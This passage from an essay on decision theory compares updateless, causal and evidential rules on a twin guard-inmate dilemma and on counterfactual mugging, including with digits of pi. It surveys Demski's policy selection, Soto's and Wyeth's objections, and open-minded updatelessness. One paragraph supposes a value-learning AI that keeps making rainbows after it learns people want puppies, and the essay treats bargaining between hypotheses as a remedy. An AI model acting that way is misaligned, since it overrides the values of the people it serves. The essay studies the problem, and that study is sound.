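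David Gauthier once defended a broader view, but in 1994 he adopted an even narrower one. According to Greene, he came to think it rational to keep to a plan only if doing so leaves the agent better off than if she had never adopted it. The hitchhiker passes this test because she would otherwise have died. A lenient guard fails it because he would have been 10 better off without the plan.

For causal twins, it matters a great deal when they get the chance to commit. According to *FDT Does Not Endorse Itself in Asymmetric Games*, an agent who saw the Twin Guard-Inmate Dilemma coming would commit to cooperating in either role. A causal agent would do so if he heard about the game before being copied, because both copies would inherit his commitment, and he expects 3.5 from cooperation and −0.5 from defection. If he hears about it after the copying but before roles are assigned, he can change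 only himself. In either role, defecting then gets him 2 more than cooperating if his twin cooperates, and 4 more if his twin defects, so if he commits at all, he commits to defecting.

The drawback is that what an agent should do then depends on accidents of timing. Two guards might work in the same prison, with the same stakes and equally similar twins, but one heard about the scheme before the copying and the other a day later, after it. The rule must also specify whether having had the chance to commit is enough. McClennen requires an actual resolution. If the opportunity is enough, the guard should act on a commitment he never made, and he can object to that just as the woman who saw the bomb could.

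### Moving the coin toss

We can apply all of these rules to one sequence of events. Engineers write a decision procedure and run it as a single agent. They then copy the agent into two machines, Tom and Tim, and shut the original down. The original cares only about what happens to him and thinks he is equally likely to become either twin. A fair coin assigns the roles, and Tom later learns that he is the guard. As in the original prison case, the inmate has no choice to make.

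The toss can come at three points. If it comes before the copying, it determines whether the left or the right machine will be the guard, and the engineers seal the result in an envelope. The toss can't come after Tom learns his role, because it determines what he learns. "Silent" means that the rule gives no verdict without a further assumption.

| How Tom decides | Toss before the procedure is written | Toss between writing and copying | Toss after copying |
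|---|---|---|---|
| UDT, with a prior that treats the coin as fair | Lenient | Lenient | Lenient |
| Meacham's rule, causal version with ur-priors | Silent | Silent | Silent |
| Greene's rule, from the start of Tom's life | Severe | Severe | Severe |
| Greene's rule, from the beginning of everything | Silent | Silent | Silent |
| Barnett's theory | Silent | Lenient | Lenient |
| CDT, with a chance to modify himself before the copying | Lenient | Lenient | Lenient |
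| CDT, with a first chance after the copying | Severe | Severe | Severe |
| EDT, with a first chance after the copying but before he learns his role | Lenient | Lenient | Lenient |

Meacham's causal rule gives no answer without a probability of being located before the copying. Greene's rule, applied from the beginning of everything, gives no answer either, because he doesn't discuss copies or coins. A plan that existed that early might shape both twins or only Tom, and Tom might or might not treat the toss as known.

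Applied from the start of Tom's life, Greene's rule does give a definite answer if his life began with the copying. His plan then can't affect Tim, so leniency leaves Tom worse off by 5 if he ignores the result of the toss and by 10 if he takes it into account. If Tom counts the original's life as his own, his plan can affect both twins, and the answer again depends on whether he treats the result as known.

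Moving the toss matters only under Barnett's theory, where it makes a clear verdict unclear. This is surprising, since defenders of leniency often appeal to a time before the coin landed. But a result already sealed in an envelope would support their case just as well. To favor leniency, an evidential twin needs a standpoint from which he hasn't learned the result. A causal twin needs one from which, in addition, a single decision still governs both twins. Tossing the coin late guarantees neither condition. If Tom is a causal agent and evaluates his policy after the copying, he will be severe even if the coin hasn't landed yet.

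The table also shows that "behind the veil of ignorance" can describe more than one position. Two people can agree that Tom should ignore his role and still disagree about leniency, because one imagines him before the copying and the other after it. UDT avoids the second problem by linking the twins through their shared procedure rather than through the effects of a plan, but its supporters must then defend that way of supposing as well as the prior.

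### How the chooser came to face the choice

Wherever the veil is placed, the agent must still know some facts. Barnett's reply to the worry that anyone could rob an agent who pays depends on her knowing that a psychologist who keeps tossing a coin until he gets tails has posed a different problem. He never gives anyone the million, so a policy of paying him only loses money.

A stranger could run the same trick with one toss per person. He tosses a coin for everyone in town, ignores the people whose coins land heads, tells the rest that they have just missed a fortune, and asks them for $5. The honest psychologist also asks only the losers for money, but he would have paid anyone who won. An agent who has lost the toss can't tell the two men apart, because in both cases she sees a coin showing tails and a man asking for $5.

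So to ask which policy is best, she has to start from some view of how people come to be in her position, not only from what is in front of her. That view determines what the other possibilities are and how much each counts. Demski asks for the same thing when he says that a decision problem should include the process that leads to it.

Often she won't know which process it was. Let h be the probability, before the toss, that the psychologist is honest. A policy of paying is then worth

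499,997.50h − 5(1 − h)

in dollars, which is positive whenever h is above about 1 in 100,000. Barnett's answer is therefore less reassuring than it sounds. His agent is safe from a trick she recognises, but if she can't tell the two men apart, she will pay unless she is almost certain that this one is cheating. A cheat can also promise a larger prize, and if her h does not fall to match, she will pay him at even longer odds.

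The guard has a similar problem. Suppose the prison governor tells Tom that a fair coin made him the guard. The governor may be telling the truth, or he may have picked Tom from the start and invented the toss because he wants lenient guards. If h is the probability that the toss was real, the policies are worth:

Lenient: −5h − 10(1 − h)

Severe: −50h

Leniency is better when h is above 2/11, or about 0.18. But Tom's role is evidence about h. A real toss makes him the guard half the time, while a governor who has already picked him makes him the guard every time. If h was 0.25 before Tom learned his role, it is 1/7 (about 0.14) afterwards, so the better choice changes from leniency to severity.

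Tom would be inconsistent if he used his role to lower h and then ignored his role when weighing the two results of the toss. If he is reasoning from behind the veil, he should use 0.25. He can't treat everything he knows about the process as known and everything about his role as unknown, because part of what he knows about the process comes from his role.

Other evidence about the process causes no such trouble, because a policy can specify how to respond to it. If Tom finds a two-headed coin in the governor's desk, he can follow a policy of being severe whenever he finds one. That policy is also best by his prior, since a guard who finds such a coin was almost certainly never going to be the inmate. So Tom can rank policies behind a veil that hides the coin's result and still take account of signs that there was never a fair toss.

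## What if the roles were never a matter of chance?

Suppose that, instead of tossing a coin, the prison makes Tom the guard if the 10,000th decimal digit of pi is even, and Tim if it is odd. The digit is 8, so Tom is the guard. As before, leniency leaves the guard 10 worse off, and severity leaves the inmate 100 worse off. If Tom hasn't worked out the digit, he may think he is equally likely to have either role, and then he prefers leniency, as he did before the coin toss. But unlike the result of a coin toss, the digit could not have been different.

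A second prison gives the job to whichever twin was born stronger, and that is also Tom. It was mathematically possible for him to be the weaker twin, but like the stronger swimmer in the lifeboat case, he may always have known he was the stronger one.

### In what sense could Tim have been the guard?

The prison might have used a different digit of pi. If it had drawn a position at random from the first ten decimals, 1415926535, Tom would have had a 0.3 chance of becoming the guard, because three of those digits are even. Leniency would then be worth −3 and severity −70. *The many counterfactuals of counterfactual mugging* suggests turning mathematical ignorance into ordinary ignorance by asking which quantity someone might have used. This works only if the prison really might have picked another position.

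Otherwise, the alternative seems possible only to someone who hasn't done the calculation. Yuan (2016), in *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction*, asks for the 10¹⁰⁰th digit of pi and observes that most people would give each possible digit a probability of about 1/10. The ordinary rules of probability forbid this seemingly sensible answer, because the digit follows from the axioms of arithmetic, and anyone certain of the axioms must be certain of the digit too. A perfect reasoner would therefore set q, Tom's probability of being the guard, at 1 before observing anything.

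To get 0.5, Tom needs a "logical prior", which assigns probabilities between 0 and 1 to mathematical statements he hasn't yet proved or refuted. His veil of ignorance must then hide the results of reasoning as well as the results of observation. A digit of pi is harder to hide than the result of a coin flip, because someone who forgets the digit can work it out again just by thinking.

### Counterfactual mugging with a digit of pi

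Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging and Logical Uncertainty* (2009) replaces the coin in his earlier puzzle with a digit of pi. The predictor tells the agent that the 10,000th digit is 8 and asks her for $100. If the digit had been odd, he would have given her $10,000, provided that she would have paid if it were even. If the agent considers odd and even equally likely beforehand, paying is the better policy, as it was with the coin.

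The next digit is 5, and the predictor must work out whether she would have paid if it had been even. It isn't obvious how he could, because an agent who calculates correctly will never find that the digit is even. Nesov has him remove the part of her program that works out whether the digit is even, put the answer "even" in its place, and run the rest.

Wei Dai objected in the comments that one could equally ask what the agent would do if 0 were odd. He argued that this question has no objective answer, so the result would depend on how the predictor chose to operate. By contrast, he said, anyone can find out what she would do if someone *told* her that the digit was even, by giving her program that message. Nesov thought the evenness of 0 and the parity of a remote digit differed only in degree, since the evenness of 0 affects far more of her thinking and so is harder to replace.

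Anything follows from a false premise, so if the digit is odd, one can prove both "if it were even, she would pay" and "if it were even, she would refuse". Commenters on *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* (2012) proposed that the predictor should believe whichever statement has the shorter proof. This is usually the statement that can be proved from her program without the long calculation of the digit. Dai asked why she should suffer if the digit had a very short proof, since the predictor would then learn little about her from the comparison.

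The prison case avoids most of this difficulty. Tim's procedure can receive the message "you are the guard" whatever the digit is, so what he would do is well defined. But it is unclear whether Tom should give any weight to a case in which Tim receives that message.

### Must an agent honour bets it made in ignorance?

*Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* argues that he should. Suppose an agent must write a program to play Nesov's game for it. The program will have time to compute the digit, but the agent doesn't. The agent only has to decide whether the program should pay when asked. Writing "pay" amounts to accepting a bet that wins $10,000 if the digit is odd and loses $100 if it is even, and an agent that thinks the two are equally likely will accept. So if a good decision theory always recommends what the agent would have committed itself to do, the program should pay even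 when the digit's parity is as obvious to it as 2 + 2 = 4.

The problem behind that argument comes from Dai's *A Problem About Bargaining and Logical Uncertainty* (2012) and closely resembles the twins' case. An agent that wants only paperclips learns that the millionth digit of pi is odd and that it therefore controls a universe that can produce either 10¹⁰ paperclips or 10²⁰ staples. If the digit had been even, an agent that wants only staples would have controlled a universe that could produce either 10²⁰ paperclips or 10¹⁰ staples. The staple agent asks for control. It argues that before either agent knew the digit, both would have agreed to swap control, since each would have preferred a 50% chance of 10²⁰ of the items it wants to a 50% chance of 10¹⁰.

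Dai doesn't say whether the paperclip agent should hand over control, but he asks how far the principle would extend if it should. One could also ask what deal the agent would have made without knowing that 1 + 1 = 2. The argument about writing a program suggests a limit. An agent that already knows the digit when it writes the program will not accept the bet, so the argument applies only to facts the agent didn't know at that point.

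One of Dai's commenters would treat digits differently from coins. On this view, an agent may learn from an observation only where it is among possibilities that all exist, but it can learn from a calculation which possibilities exist. Tom can therefore ignore the world where the digit is odd, because there is no such world. This is a good reason to treat the cases differently if both results of a coin toss happen somewhere. But if only one result happens anywhere, the other doesn't exist either, and by the same argument Tom would be severe in both cases.

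### Choosing a policy partway through the reasoning

Demski (2017), in *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems*, proposes that an agent should choose its policy early in its reasoning and finish reasoning afterwards. His agent uses logical induction, a method that gives probabilities to mathematical statements and improves them as it runs, much as market prices improve when traders exploit mistakes. The agent will run for n steps in all. After a much smaller number of steps, f(n), it picks a policy by the beliefs it has at that stage. The policy takes the agent's final beliefs as input and returns an act:

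p\* = the policy p that maximises E_f(n)(U | policy = p)

act = p\*(P_n)

Here E_f(n) is the expectation at the early stage and P_n represents the final beliefs. One of Demski's examples is f(n) = log n. With base-2 logarithms, an agent that runs for a million steps picks its policy after about 20 steps.

The later steps are still useful, because the policy can depend on their results. Tom might adopt the policy "be lenient if leniency turns out to harm the guard less than it helps the inmate", and work out the harm and benefit later. If the digit is still unsettled when he chooses, this policy looks better than severity, and he keeps to it after computing the digit. Similarly, Demski's agent ends up paying in Nesov's game as long as the digit is too hard for it to compute by the early stage.

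An agent can end up with less money if too little is hidden from her when she chooses a policy. In a version of Newcomb's problem called Agent Simulates Predictor, the agent can think for longer than the predictor and so calculate exactly what he predicted. If she does this before settling on a policy, she will take both boxes, because she now treats the prediction as fixed. The predictor can foresee this, so he leaves the opaque box empty. If she instead settles on taking only the opaque box at a stage he can simulate, he fills it.

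Demski himself calls policy selection "just a dirty trick". It works only if someone picks f so that the agent chooses its policy after its beliefs have become sensible but before it learns the critical fact, and Demski has no principle for picking f. If f grows more slowly, the agent will also pay when the digit is easier to compute, but it will take longer to reach reasonable policies. For some facts there may be no suitable stage. If the prison had used the first digit of pi, Tom would probably have known it before he could form a sensible view about prisons.

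Richard Ngo later suggested using an even earlier stage to decide how to use the early one. In the example above, the first choice would then come after about four steps. Martín Soto, who has worked with Demski on these questions, replied that extra stages give more protection against harmful knowledge but also leave more to a chooser who knows very little.

### What goes wrong when the veil hides too much

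Demski's *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (2024) describes an agent whose prior assigns a 50% chance to ending up in Lizard World. The lizards there admire agents who update, and richly reward anyone whose whole policy is to do so. An updateless agent on Earth, where there are no such lizards, may therefore refuse to pay in counterfactual mugging to qualify for their reward. Demski thinks this is a serious problem because an agent needs a broad prior to learn much about the world, and a broad prior will include many strange possibilities.

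Suppose that at first Tom gives a probability of 0.1 to a lizard world that would pay him 1,000 if his policy as guard were severity. He soon dismisses the idea, and later works out the digit. His verdict depends on when he picks his policy:

| When Tom picks his policy | Chance of lizards | Chance of being guard, if there is a prison | Lenient | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before dismissing the lizards | 0.1 | 0.5 | −4.5 | 55 |
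| After that, but before computing the digit | 0 | 0.5 | −5 | −50 |
| After computing the digit | 0 | 1 | −10 | 0 |

He is lenient only if he chooses his policy at the middle stage. At the first stage, planning to be lenient once he has ruled out lizards doesn't solve the problem, because the lizards would be paying him for what he does in the prison. One commenter replied that other imaginary creatures might reward the opposite policy. Demski agreed that he had overstated the point but doubted that everything would cancel out.

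Even a sensible prior can become hard to follow. In another of Demski's examples, the predictor returns every week and always uses the same digit. Each time, he asks the agent for $100 and would have given her $10,000 if the digit had been different. Over fifty years, she pays $260,000 for the sake of $26 million that she knows she can never receive. By her prior, the hundredth payment is as good a deal as the first, but Demski expects that many people who would pay at first would feel foolish by the hundredth.

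Demski considers a rule he calls Eventual Learning, under which the agent judges policies by a prior that lags behind its evidence but keeps being updated. Such an agent pays for a while and then stops. Demski doesn't insist that every rational agent must follow this rule, and it has an obvious drawback, since an agent that foresaw the change would want to bind itself to keep paying. Cole Wyeth objects more strongly to the frozen prior. In *Existing UDTs test the limits of Bayesianism (and consistency)* (2025), he complains that an agent could follow a stupid strategy forever because it was once wrong about mathematics, and says he would not build a robot that way.

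### Soto's argument that no general rule will work

*Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* (Soto, 2024) traces both drawbacks to the choice of whether to let an act depend on a fact. An agent that does so can respond well when the fact matters, but others may exploit the way it responds. In chicken, if one driver will swerve on seeing that the other won't, the other has a reason to go straight. Soto argues that which facts are safe to respond to depends on the agent's beliefs, so no general rule can identify them. Each agent has to rely on its prior before learning whether that prior was any good.

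Agents with different priors may also adopt policies that clash. If two drivers in a game of chicken each decide, after a moment's thought, that the other will probably swerve, and each commits to going straight, they crash. So two updateless agents may fail to cooperate even though each has followed the best policy given its prior.

Eliezer Yudkowsky replied in the comments that updateless agents don't need to avoid information, because they can learn whatever they like and still respond as their earlier selves would have wanted. Soto agreed, but said the problem remains, because the earlier self must decide which acts may depend on which facts. The lizard example supports Soto, since Tom can learn that there are no lizards and still be bound by a policy he chose to please them.

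Another commenter proposed updating on calculations but not on observations. An agent who does this never has a reason to avoid thinking, and still pays when the predictor uses a coin. She does badly when the predictor uses a digit, but the commenter expected such cases to be rare. Soto answered that philosophers have long doubted whether the two kinds of information can be sharply distinguished, and that other agents might gain by not following the rule. *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever* also lists ignoring the results of reasoning as an idea that nobody yet knows how to make work.

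### Letting the agent revise its prior

In *Open-minded updatelessness* (2023), Macé, Clifton and Kollin consider agents who encounter a possibility they had never thought of. Their example is a game of chicken against a predictor. Alice has decided to go straight whatever happens, expecting the predictor to foresee this and swerve. Then she sees the predictor going straight. For the first time, it occurs to her that some predictors may be crazy and go straight regardless. She would lose 10 by crashing and 1 by swerving.

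A closed-minded agent keeps to her plan, while an open-minded one asks what probability she should have given to crazy predictors at the start and follows the policy that is best by that revised prior. If that probability is p, a policy of going straight loses her 10p on average, because sane predictors would have swerved. A policy of swerving when the predictor goes straight loses her 1, so she swerves if p is above 0.1. She is still updateless, because p is the probability she should have given to his being crazy before she saw what he did.

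A sane predictor can exploit this by going straight just to put the idea into her head. She then loses 1 against him, whereas a closed-minded agent would have lost nothing. Macé and colleagues accept this loss because she could avoid it only by following a policy that she now thinks was a mistake from the start. They leave open how she should set the revised prior. Pettigrew writes in *How should your beliefs change when your awareness grows?* that philosophers have no satisfactory account of this.

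Tom had already considered that the digit might be even or odd, so computing it is not an example of growing awareness. Macé and colleagues don't say whether an agent should update on mathematical results. Their idea applies more naturally to the twin who was born stronger. If it had never occurred to Tom that he might have been the weaker one, he would have seen no reason to be lenient. Once somebody suggests it, he has to ask what probability he should have given it, and he should be lenient if that probability is above about 0.09.

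Demski made a more definite proposal in *Geometric UDT* (2025). He divides the prior into hypotheses and treats them as parties bargaining over the policy. If they can't agree, the agent does what it would do if it updated on everything. Otherwise it picks the policy that maximises the product of the hypotheses' gains over that fallback, considering only policies that leave no hypothesis worse off.

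Applied to the prison, this makes Tom severe. Under the hypothesis that the digit is even, severity gives him 0 and leniency gives him −10, so he has nothing to gain from a deal. The result changes if there is a second prison where Tom is the guard if the same digit is *odd*. Severity in both prisons then gives him −100 under either hypothesis, while leniency in both gives him −10. Leniency leaves him 90 better off under each hypothesis, so he is lenient.

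The verdict also depends on how he divides up his prior. If he puts both parities into a single hypothesis, leniency is better by 45 on average, and he is lenient even with only one prison. Someone still has to decide which possibilities can be traded off against each other, which is much the same as deciding what the veil should hide. Another weakness, which Demski concedes, is that the product gives no guidance when policies rank in exactly opposite order under two hypotheses, since no policy can then benefit both.

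Demski's main concern is with AI systems that have to learn what people value. Suppose such a system is unsure whether people want puppies or rainbows, and rainbows take fewer resources to make. If, under each hypothesis, people also care about what happens in worlds where the other is true, an updateless system may always make rainbows, even after it learns that people want puppies. In Demski's example, that policy is worth 100 by the prior, against 95 for making whatever people turn out to want. Bargaining between the hypotheses prevents this, because the policy is worse than the fallback when judged by the puppy hypothesis. A commenter answered that if people's values do extend to other worlds in this way, always making rainbows is correct. Demski replied that people should prefer the method that does better by their true values, even when they don't know what those are.

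The approach is still unfinished. Demski's summary page *Open-Minded Updatelessness*, last edited in May 2026, describes it as an attempt to combine the advantages of updating and not updating by allowing some changes in probabilities.

### When the fact is older than the agent

Someone else settles whether an agent exists before the agent can choose anything. In Demski's Planting Flowers case, a creator reads an agent's program and runs it only if it will plant flowers. Suppose existing is worth 100 to the agent and planting flowers reduces that value by 10. A policy of planting is worth 90 and one of not planting is worth 0, but an agent that knows it exists gains nothing by planting. Policy selection leads it to plant only if it picks its policy before working out that it exists. Demski notes that policy selection would fail to do this if the agent were given facts about itself from the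 start, which might seem a reasonable way to build it.

Tom's strength may also be something he knows from the start. The next table compares the two prisons, assuming that both twins follow the same policy:

| How Tom decides | A digit of pi picks the guard | The twin born stronger is the guard |
|---|---|---|
| He updates on everything | Severe | Severe |
| He updates on calculations but not observations | Severe once he has computed the digit | Lenient, if his prior gives even odds |
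| UDT, with a prior that gives even odds | Lenient | Lenient |
| Policy selection | Lenient if he picks a policy before computing the digit | Lenient if he picks a policy before knowing his strength |
| Eventual Learning | Lenient at first, then severe | Lenient at first, then severe |
| Open-minded updatelessness | Left open | Lenient if his revised prior gives him a fair chance of being weaker |
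| Geometric UDT, with one prison and a hypothesis for each role | Severe | Severe |
| Wyeth's alternative | Lenient if he binds himself before computing the digit | Severe if he already knows his strength |

Wyeth proposes instead that an agent bind itself using everything it knows at the time, preferably after learning the basic facts about its world. He thinks this would serve an agent about as well as UDT, except perhaps around the moment of its creation. That exception covers the twin who was born stronger, because he never had a chance to bind himself before knowing his strength.

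Updating only on calculations fits the idea that Tom might have been born weaker but the digit could not have been odd. However, it has a strange consequence if the governor tells Tom that the digit is 8. Hearing this is an observation, so Tom sets it aside and is lenient. If he then checks the governor's arithmetic and finds it correct, he becomes severe, even if he never doubted the governor's word.
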